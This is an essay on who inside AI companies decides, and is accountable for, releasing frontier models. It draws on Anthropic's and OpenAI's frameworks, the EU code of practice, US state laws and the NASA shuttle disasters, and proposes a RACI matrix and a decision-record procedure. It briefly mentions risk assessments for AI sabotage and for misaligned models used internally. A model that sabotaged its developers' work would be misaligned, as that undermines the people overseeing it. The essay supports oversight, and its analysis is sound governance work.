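The company did break its rules and then relax them, but the original rules were poor. A three-month deadline encouraged frequent tests over thorough ones, and the required margin could not be measured, so nobody could comply with it.

Fixed thresholds do not remove the need for judgement, either. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

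Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. The argument is plausible, but every competing company can make it, and the executives who rely on it also benefit from it. This makes Anthropic's extra approval by the board and trust valuable.

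Leaders can also choose to be more careful than the rules require. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for that decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection is hard to answer with a company policy, because a leader who is free to hold back a dangerous model is also free to release the next one, and people outside the company have no say in either choice. Assigning RACI roles to employees and directors cannot give outsiders a say, although if the roles were clear, a regulator would at least know whom to question.

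A second criticism is that the rules hardly bind anyone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one, partly because it deals with misaligned models used inside the company. But the critic concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. If "sufficiently minimize" has no agreed meaning, it will almost never be possible to show that the person with the A in the RACI chart has broken the rule.

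How easily a company can change its rules matters for the same reason. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, as in April, when the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's board must approve each change. At OpenAI, the leadership that must follow the Preparedness Framework can also amend it on the advisory group's recommendation, although the board could presumably step in. Anthropic's rule is better, because a limit on leaders' power does little to restrain them if they can rewrite it themselves.

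The companies' arguments mostly support discretion over technical matters, such as which tests to run and which safeguards to require, and don't justify leaving names out. A chief executive with complete freedom to decide can still sign the decision, and a company can change its tests every month without changing who is accountable for them. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore lose very little flexibility by filling the blanks in the table below.

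| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? (R) | In-house experts | Authors of the two reports unnamed; the Safety Advisory Group assesses them |
| Whom must the decider consult? (C) | Staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The group advises, but leadership can proceed without it |
| Who accepts the residual risk? (A) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
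| Who permits the launch? (A) | The same two, or possibly the officer alone between reports | The same person who accepts the risk |
| Who oversees the decision? (I) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, told afterwards | Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports |
| What can the board do? | Must approve, with the trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | May reverse a decision |
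| Who can pause internal activity? | No separate holder named | Safety, security and research teams, after a serious alarm |
| Who can change the policy? (A) | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |
| What is left open? | How to break a tie; who decides that the comparison plays a major role; who approves analyses between reports | Who may be a designee; who must act first on an alarm; who approves a restart |

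## What laws and government agreements require of the assignment

The main laws on advanced AI require companies to assess a model's risks before releasing it, but none specifies who in the company must accept those risks. The laws are much more specific about whom the company must inform. The European Union's voluntary code gives the most detailed division of work. Three US states require large developers to publish and follow their own procedures, and a White House agreement adds promises with dates but no penalties.

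### What the European code requires before a release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, because failures or misuse of these models could do serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Its drafters expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

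The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act but is not conclusive evidence that it does. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

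Under Measure 4.1, a company defines acceptable risk in its written safety framework and applies that definition to each model, normally using tiers of ability. For computer intrusion, one tier might be helping a beginner break into a poorly defended network, and a higher tier might be breaking into a hospital's network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

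The company then judges each risk separately and all of them together. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

Under these measures, a chief executive who holds the A for risk acceptance can refuse a model that meets the criteria but cannot approve one that fails them. In the US military, by contrast, a sufficiently senior official can accept a risk rated High.

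However, the company writes the criteria, so much of the discretion belongs to whoever approves the framework. At least two weeks before the model goes on the market, the framework must have the approvals that the company's own rules require. Later changes need a written explanation, but Measure 1.3 sets no waiting period for them. A company could therefore loosen a criterion that a model would otherwise fail shortly before launch, if it could still justify the new criterion. The matrix should have a separate row for changes to the criteria, with the A held by someone who isn't waiting to launch a model. Anthropic's rule that its board must approve policy changes would serve this purpose.

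The code does not specify who within a company is accountable (the A in RACI) for the release decision. Its rules apply to "Signatories", meaning whole companies. Each signatory must describe in its framework how it allocates responsibility, and explain in a report on each model how it decided to proceed and whether outside advice played a part. The regulator can therefore learn something about who decided, but a company could probably satisfy the wording without naming anyone.

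### Fitting the code's four duties into a RACI matrix

Measure 8.1 divides risk management into four continuing duties. It also describes an example arrangement, shown in the second column below. A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have complied, but it may choose a different one that suits its structure.

| Duty | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Nearest letter | Where the letter doesn't fit |
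|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | I for each release | The body supervises the whole process, which is more than being told the result |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | A for managing the risk; R for the managers | Managing a risk is different from accepting it |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | R for risk assessment; C for the launch | The code doesn't specify whether this executive can stop a launch |
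| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | R for a separate audit row | The work covers the whole system of controls, not one release |

RACI fits the code poorly because it assigns people to tasks, while the code gives them ongoing duties. A head of internal audit, for example, has no obvious letter in the row for a particular launch, but still has to check whether the company handles launches properly.

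Companies are most likely to misread the duty of ownership. The code's examples of owners are the heads of research and product, who have a strong interest in launching. They are well placed to manage a risk because they control the engineers and the schedule. But if a company assumes that the owner of a risk also accepts it, the head of product could approve the dangers of his own product. The code doesn't require the owner to accept the risk, and NIST's rules for federal computer systems forbid the equivalent. The matrix should list managing the risk and accepting it in separate rows.

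The support executive, who could be a chief risk officer, is in charge of the risk assessments and is meant to balance the owners' influence. The chief executive couldn't fill this post in the model arrangement because her job includes research and product development. In smaller companies, the code requires only that someone in senior management has the task, and a single board member can take on the oversight.

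Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people with these duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A head of evaluation who is refused computing time for a two-week test could cite this measure in her complaint.

Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Its examples include pay and reporting arrangements that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a company that lacked one wouldn't automatically be in breach.

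Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep track of its key decisions on risk and be able to show them to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models. The signatory doesn't have to keep the information in one place and may compile it when the office asks. This makes the rule a weak way to establish who decided, because a summary compiled two years later from emails and meeting notes depends on what people chose to write down.

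The AI Office is marked I (informed). It receives the report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends, without delay, its reasons for accepting the risks. The code does not require the company to wait for the office's approval before launch.

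### California and New York make companies keep their own rules

The three state laws are very similar. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In force | Review before release | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company describes how it "approaches" the review | None |
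| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The company describes "in detail" how it "handles" the review | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The company describes how it "approaches" the review | Every year, from 2028 |

California's law came first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor signed it on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the framework. The act doesn't specify what these practices should be or who should take part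 in them.

The review must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. This is useful because few legal duties apply that early.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This requirement affects the matrix more than any other part of the law. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework states that the chief executive must approve every release of a dangerous model, and the head of product approves one instead, the company has broken state law, even though SB 53 itself does not require the chief executive's approval.

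The drawback of a precise framework is that it is easier to violate than a vague one. A lawyer who wanted to protect the company would have good reason to write "senior leadership reviews the assessment" without naming the positions. That wording might well be enough, since the law only requires the company to describe its approach.

New York's wording leaves less room for this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The January bill to rewrite it, the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a description "in detail". An office within the state's financial regulator could reasonably object that "senior leadership" does not describe in detail who decides. The bill also lets that office consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for a table of roles without a new law.

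The bill requires large developers to give the state the names of three people who will receive official questions. This role gives them no power over releases, so a company shouldn't confuse them with the people marked accountable (A) in its RACI matrix.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, defends California's approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. That expertise is a good reason to let companies choose the tests, but a weaker reason to let them leave out who makes the decision, since naming a post requires no technical expertise.

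California law also gives directors an I (informed) role that executives cannot easily remove. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. An evaluator's warning can therefore reach the board even if the chief executive has already approved the model, though perhaps three months late. Illinois has a similar rule. New York has no protections for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

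### Illinois sends an auditor to check who has power

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits cover the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law.

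The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the audit in more detail. The auditor must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for putting the controls into practice. This is the closest that any of the three laws comes to requiring an inspection of the RACI matrix. The auditor has to check both that someone holds the post and that this person has the power to act. An audit could report, for example, that a company has appointed a head of safety but that she has never been able to delay a launch.

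The same text bars financial ties between the auditor and the company, and forbids linking the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the lead auditor signs the report. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

In the audit row, the outside firm is therefore responsible (R), and the lead auditor is accountable (A) for the findings. The auditor has no letter in the risk acceptance row. If a company followed its framework and released a very dangerous model that the framework allowed, the audit could find no violations. A yearly audit will also usually reach a given model months after its release.

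### The White House accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the government's AI task force, the White House published deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

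| Deadline | Commitment | Effect on the matrix | What the deadlines leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An R for monitoring | Whom the team reports to, and whether it can stop a model |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | An R for an outside audit | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | A row for planning the controls | Who approves the roadmap |
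| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | A row for setting the standards | Who can grant exceptions |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | At least an I for the committee | Whether the committee can block a release |

The agreement is voluntary. Its last commitment is particularly loose, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking the commitment.

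The dates also limit what the first meeting can achieve. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and convenes its committee on 31 January, the auditor has only one month to work, so the directors will probably have a signed contract but few findings.

The accord could still improve some matrices. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees risk from outside the board, so a committee of independent directors would give the board its own channel. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that could carry out the review, so the company may need to change little. Companies that have published little about who checks their models would gain the most.

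### Federal agencies that use AI

Federal agencies rarely release AI models, but they have to decide whether to use them, for example to help rank applications for benefits. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues management rules for agencies, set requirements for these decisions in memorandum M-25-21.

The strictest requirements applied to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency had to test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. The assessment had to include the results of an independent review and a documented acceptance of the risk.

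These two items fill cells in the RACI matrix that the state laws leave to the company. The reviewer is responsible (R) for checking the assessment, and a second person is accountable (A) for accepting the risk. Keeping both items on file lets an inspector see whether the second person accepted a risk that the reviewer had warned about.

M-25-21 binds agencies but not their suppliers, although an agency may ask a supplier for the evidence it needs. OMB's rules on AI also change quickly. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum only about a year old, so an agency should check which version applies before it copies the roles.

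### The cells that remain blank

Arranged by the rows of a release matrix, the duties in the European code and the state laws look like this.

| Row | EU code | State laws | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the tests suffice | Independent outsiders take part unless an exception applies | The company describes how it uses outsiders | Who has the A |
| Accept the residual risk | Criteria set in advance, with a safety margin | A review before release or extensive internal use | Who has the A |
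| Permit the launch | Only if the risks are acceptable | No approval from the state | Who has the A, and who can stop the launch |
| Report on the model | The AI Office receives the full report | The public gets a summary by the release date | Who signs the report |
| Report a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Who decides that an event qualifies |

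The I (Informed) cells are the most complete because a legislature can easily check whether a report arrived within 72 hours. To choose the right person to accept a risk, it would have to know a company's structure well. A rule that named the chief executive would suit a company with one main product, but the chief executive of a conglomerate that releases dozens of models might sign in a hurry.

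A law could avoid this problem by requiring each company to name the person who is accountable (the A in the matrix) without specifying which post that person must hold. The company could still organise itself as it chose, and the regulator would know whom to question.

The last row also needs an owner. The time limits generally start when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. If a night-shift engineer sees the evidence on Friday and nobody has the authority to declare an incident until Monday, a 72-hour limit could be nearly over. One person on each shift should be accountable (A) for deciding whether an incident has happened.

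### Why an A does not move legal liability

The three state laws penalise the developer, which in practice means a company. A board can assign the accountable role (A) to the chief safety officer, but the attorney general would still sue the company. The matrix is an internal agreement, so it cannot bind regulators or victims.

Assigning roles is more complicated at OpenAI because its legal duties fall to two different companies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for following the European code. Its board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes.

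However, the framework refers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, and there the chief executive or a designee accepts the risk. The Irish company could therefore have to answer to European regulators for a decision made at its US parent. The newer framework gives the Irish directors oversight and requires OpenAI to present important changes to it to them, but it doesn't state that they can keep a model off the European market.

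If they can't, the Irish company is accountable without authority. OpenAI could correct this by adding a row for release in the EU and giving the Irish board stop authority in it. The chief executive would still decide whether the model was ready, but the directors could refuse to offer it in Europe if the evidence didn't satisfy the code. The same change would work for any company whose subsidiary is accountable for a model the parent controls.

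A fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, so it is unlikely to change a launch decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Large claims would more likely come from people who suffered harm.

Those people can't rely on all of the new laws directly. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a hospital that lost patients in an AI-assisted attack could still try to sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the company's carelessness caused the harm. The New York bill preserves the company's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

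### When an individual can be liable

Under general US law, a victim can usually sue an officer who personally took part in a wrongful act, as well as the company. An executive who ordered staff to hide a failed test from customers would be at much greater risk of being held personally liable than one who honestly misjudged a difficult result.

Directors and officers also have duties to the company itself. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. In 2023, another Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers have a similar duty of oversight within their own areas. Plaintiffs in such cases have to prove bad faith,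 which is difficult, and damages normally go to the company rather than the victims.

A few laws go further and punish executives for failing to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. He argued that he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The court ruled that he could be guilty because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined only $250, but executives in the food and drug industries have worried about the principle ever since.

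In the matrix's terms, Park had delegated the work (R) but was still accountable for it (A). His liability depended on his actual power, and the court accepted that an executive who was truly powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. None of the three state AI laws penalises executives in this way. Such a penalty would be much easier to enforce if companies already had to name the person who accepts the risk.

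Naming an executive in the matrix probably makes her an easier target in some cases, because a signed acceptance proves that she knew about the danger. But leaving the cell blank offers little protection. A court can use emails and testimony to establish who had power, and a board without any system for overseeing a deadly risk is open to the same complaint that the Blue Bell shareholder made. A record of a careful decision can also help the executive who made it, since it shows what she asked and why she was satisfied. Companies commonly insure their officers and pay their legal costs, within limits, and an executive should ask about both before accepting the A for a dangerous model.

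## Making, recording and reopening the go/no-go decision

A company can assign every role in its matrix correctly and still make a bad decision if the person deciding never hears what the evaluators found. Official investigators reconstructed who knew what and when in NASA's two space shuttle disasters. Both times, engineers had serious doubts that did not reach the people in charge, or reached them in a much weaker form.

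### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Before each shuttle launch, manufacturers certified their parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. The shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, then reviewed the results, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, chaired the final review. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed these steps, but that the paperwork never mentioned the problem with the boosters' O-rings. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, had waived a launch restriction concerning the O-rings for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew the restriction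 existed.

The final review took place on 15 January. Twelve days later, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and on a conference call that evening the company's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

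Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about 30. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

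Boisjoly testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. Lund agreed: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved it, because earlier flights had survived with damaged seals. Mulloy pointed to 24 successful flights under the existing launch rules, but even if one launch in 20 destroyed the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.95<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.29).

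Moore, Aldrich and the launch director never learned of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone late that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Hardy remembered a full discussion in which everyone was free to speak, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Even if both were right, the last safeguard that night was an engineer's willingness to contradict his bosses in front of their customer.

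### Columbia and the independent technical authority

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 81.9 seconds after launch. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but program managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the damage was dangerous without the images they needed to judge it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) states that "NASA inverted this burden of proof".

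The warnings also got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. Staff cut a 40-minute briefing on the damage to a three-minute item for the managers' meeting. The foam was about 640 times larger than the objects used to calibrate the damage model, but this appeared at the bottom of one slide, where a busy manager could easily have missed it. Safety staff attended the meetings but said very little.

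Those safety staff depended on the shuttle program for most of their funding. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its head never got that authority, and safety work still depended on other programs and centres for funding.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded separately by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Only the new authority would be allowed to waive technical requirements. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

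NASA (2013) traces its technical authority and its protection of dissent to the board's findings. Its governance handbook (NASA, 2020, amended December 2023) describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which are funded separately from the programs they check. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a program must follow a technical authority's rulings on that authority's own requirements, though the program's managers can ask for a review at a higher level. The program manager is still "ultimately responsible" for safety and success. In a RACI matrix, the manager would be accountable (A) for the program, and the technical authority would be accountable for waivers, which would have a separate row.

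NASA's *Technical Authority Process* cites the principle that people cannot grade their own work, but it lets an engineer with technical authority also serve as a program's systems engineering manager, subject to extra provisions. A small AI company may need a similar compromise, and should then have someone else check whatever that person built.

Some evidence suggests that independent checks help. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies US Air Force launches and has no stake in their cost or schedule, told the Columbia investigators that 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their rockets and budgets, so independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

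### How far the comparison with software holds

An AI company can release a model to 200 customers first and withdraw it within minutes, so it can reasonably begin with less evidence than NASA needed for a shuttle launch, which was irreversible within seconds. This doesn't apply if the company publishes the model's weights, because it can't withdraw them.

In other respects, the AI company's task is harder. Thiokol's engineers knew the temperatures at which the O-rings had worked, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Challenger's failure was obvious immediately, whereas a criminal could misuse a model for months before anyone noticed. AI companies also release updates far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so the full procedure below is practical only for major releases.

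Communication failures in other industries are the most relevant to AI release decisions, because in any industry summaries lose detail, deadlines pressure people, and employees hesitate to contradict their managers.

### The meeting, step by step

1. Before testing starts, the company writes down which results would block the release. Someone who is not waiting to launch the model approves these criteria, and the company may tighten them later but not loosen them for this release. Shortly before Columbia's last flight, a NASA manager lowered the required safety factor for a booster part from 1.4 to 1.25 after a cursory briefing, to keep to the schedule. The opposite problem arose before Challenger, when Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule at the last minute.
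2. The evidence file closes five working days before the meeting. It contains the full test reports, the statements of residual risk and a list of tests that nobody ran. People can still add bad news after the deadline. If the product manager wants to add good news, the meeting moves to a later date.
3. The decider, the head of evaluation, the lead evaluators, an engineer who knows the safeguards, the product manager, and security and legal staff attend. If neither the head of evaluation nor her deputy can come, the company postpones the meeting.
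4. The evaluators present their findings directly to the decider. The product manager may respond but does not summarise the findings for them.
5. The decider asks each person by name whether they object, starting with the most junior. If nobody does, she appoints someone to argue against the release. Leaders of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which the Columbia investigators admired, hold management responsible for a critical examination whenever no minority opinion comes up.
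6. The decider chooses an outcome and explains it. She doesn't take a vote.
7. She signs the record before the release, after any dissenters have checked that it states their objections correctly.
8. Everyone marked I receives the record at least 24 hours before the release. The delay gives directors time to intervene and staff time to report anything that has changed.

A final check of this kind helps only if the people with bad news attend. NASA's mission managers held one on the morning of Challenger's launch and discussed the ice on the launch pad, but apparently nobody mentioned the O-rings.

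### Five outcomes and the evidence for each

A staged release is a release with conditions, but it has its own row here because each new stage needs another decision.

| Outcome | Evidence needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The exact version and its safeguards meet every criterion | Monitoring starts |
| Go with conditions | The model meets the criteria if certain limits hold, and someone can check that they do | A named person checks each condition |
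| Staged release | The risk is acceptable for the first group, and the company can cut off access | The decider meets again before each expansion |
| Hold | An important question is open, and more work could answer it | A named person answers it by a set date |
| No-go | The model fails a criterion and no available safeguard would fix this | The team must change the model or its intended use and apply again |

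A hold needs less evidence than any other decision, since an inconclusive test is enough to justify it. It should therefore be the default when people cannot agree on what the results mean.

A staged release doesn't justify avoiding this default, because a small first stage reveals only common faults. If 200 firms each have 50 conversations a day with the model for two weeks, that makes 140,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 75% chance of appearing in them. For a fault that occurs once in ten million, the chance is only about 1.4%, yet a public chatbot with ten million conversations a day would produce it about once a day. Good results from the first stage therefore can't replace tests for rare and severe dangers.

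### One decider with a committee of advisers

A committee knows more than any one of its members and makes it harder for a single enthusiastic executive to push a launch through. But members can mistake silence for agreement, and each can rely on someone else to object. When Marshall Space Flight Center's director asked about the O-rings on the morning of the Challenger launch, his staff told him that everyone had agreed there was no problem. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

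Under NASA's current handbook, a council reviews each program and a single "Decision Authority" determines whether it is ready to proceed. An AI company should do the same, so that its executives can question the evidence together while one of them is accountable for the result. A vote makes more sense for a board committee that has to consent to a grave risk, since its job is to check someone else's decision.

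### Advice, required agreement or the power to stop

The Challenger launch decision shows how little effect advice can have. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended, citing the cold O-rings, the ice and the rough seas facing the recovery ships. NASA's managers replied that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. They told Aldrich about the ships but apparently not about the O-rings.

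Requiring someone's agreement is a stronger safeguard, but it also failed that night. Hardy refused to launch if Thiokol objected, which effectively gave the company a veto. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. A veto should therefore belong to someone whose income does not depend on the launch and whose manager cannot overrule the decision.

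A formal power to stop a release can fail in practice. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the investigators found that managers sometimes disregarded safety "time outs". A company should log every stop and who lifted it. If nobody has used the power for a year, a drill would show whether it works.

For a model that could cause grave harm, the safest choice is to require agreement before launch and give several people the power to stop the model afterwards. The matrix already requires that agreement through its separate rows for the tests and the safeguards. Advice is enough for minor updates, where a veto would cause more delay than the risk justifies.

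### Who has to prove what

People who want to release the model should have to show that it meets the criteria. Those who object need to show only that the evidence falls short. Boisjoly and his colleagues had done this when they pointed out that nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold.

Critics of this rule can object that no one can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a strict burden of proof would block every release. Delay also hurts people who would benefit from the model. Setting the criteria in advance addresses most of this objection, because it fixes how much evidence is enough, and the criteria can require less when the possible harm is small. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost $5 million, and the feared accident would cost $1 billion. The tests are worth the money if they reduce the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point.

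Objectors also have a duty to give reasons. NASA requires a formal dissent to have a clear and sound rationale. An evaluator who thinks the model is dangerous should name the missing test or the result that worries her, but she shouldn't have to quantify the danger. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, because the tests had not yet produced the data he needed.

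### Deadlock and absence

When people in NASA's separate lines of authority disagree, the dispute goes up to the next level in each line, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. Under the handbook, a dissenter can take it as far as the agency's head. In an AI company, a dispute between the head of evaluation and a product executive would go to the chief executive. If the chief executive is a party to it, it should go to a board committee.

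The model stays unreleased, or withdrawn, until someone resolves the dispute. The committee should have a deadline, perhaps five working days, so that its inaction doesn't turn one objection into a permanent veto. If it misses the deadline, the hold continues and the whole board learns why.

The company should also name a deputy in advance for when the decider is ill or unreachable. The deputy can hold or withdraw any model and approve minor releases, but cannot accept a grave risk. A launch may therefore have to wait until the chief executive is available, but that delay is a minor drawback.

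### The decision record

The record should be short enough for a director to read in ten minutes, with links to the full evidence.

| Field | What it states | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Model version, safeguards, users and proposed date | People later apply the approval to a different version |
| Criteria and results | Each criterion, the result and the margin | The applicant reports only the successes |
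| Exceptions | Every criterion set aside, by whom, and how often before | Mulloy's superiors did not know about his six waivers |
| Evidence | Full reports, missing tests, and when the decider received them | Columbia's managers got a few minutes and a crowded slide |
| Residual risk | The signed acceptance, with its limits | Readers cannot tell the risk judgement from the business decision |
| Advice | What each consulted person recommended, including changes of mind and the reasons | Thiokol reversed its advice within half an hour |
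| Dissent | The objection in the dissenter's words, and the decider's reply | Marshall's director heard only that staff had resolved a "concern" |
| Outcome and reasons | One of the five outcomes, and why the decider chose it | Nobody can later check the reasoning |
| Conditions | Each condition, who checks it and how often | A condition has no owner |
| Reopening | Expiry date, and the events that void the approval | Staff argue about it during an emergency |
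| Signature and notices | The decider's name, role and time of signing; who was told, and when | Several people each believe that another decided |

The company should complete the record before the launch, because people who already know how a release turned out will remember their doubts differently. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, management's decision on a dissent goes to the dissenter and into the project's permanent record. An AI company could adopt this rule with almost no effort.

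### A route for dissent around the decider

An evaluator who is overruled in the meeting needs another way to raise a serious concern. At NASA, a dissenter and the person she disagrees with first write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions. They jointly present these to the next level of management, and she can appeal the decision made there. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to her and to the managers above. The technical authorities guide dissents through these steps, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

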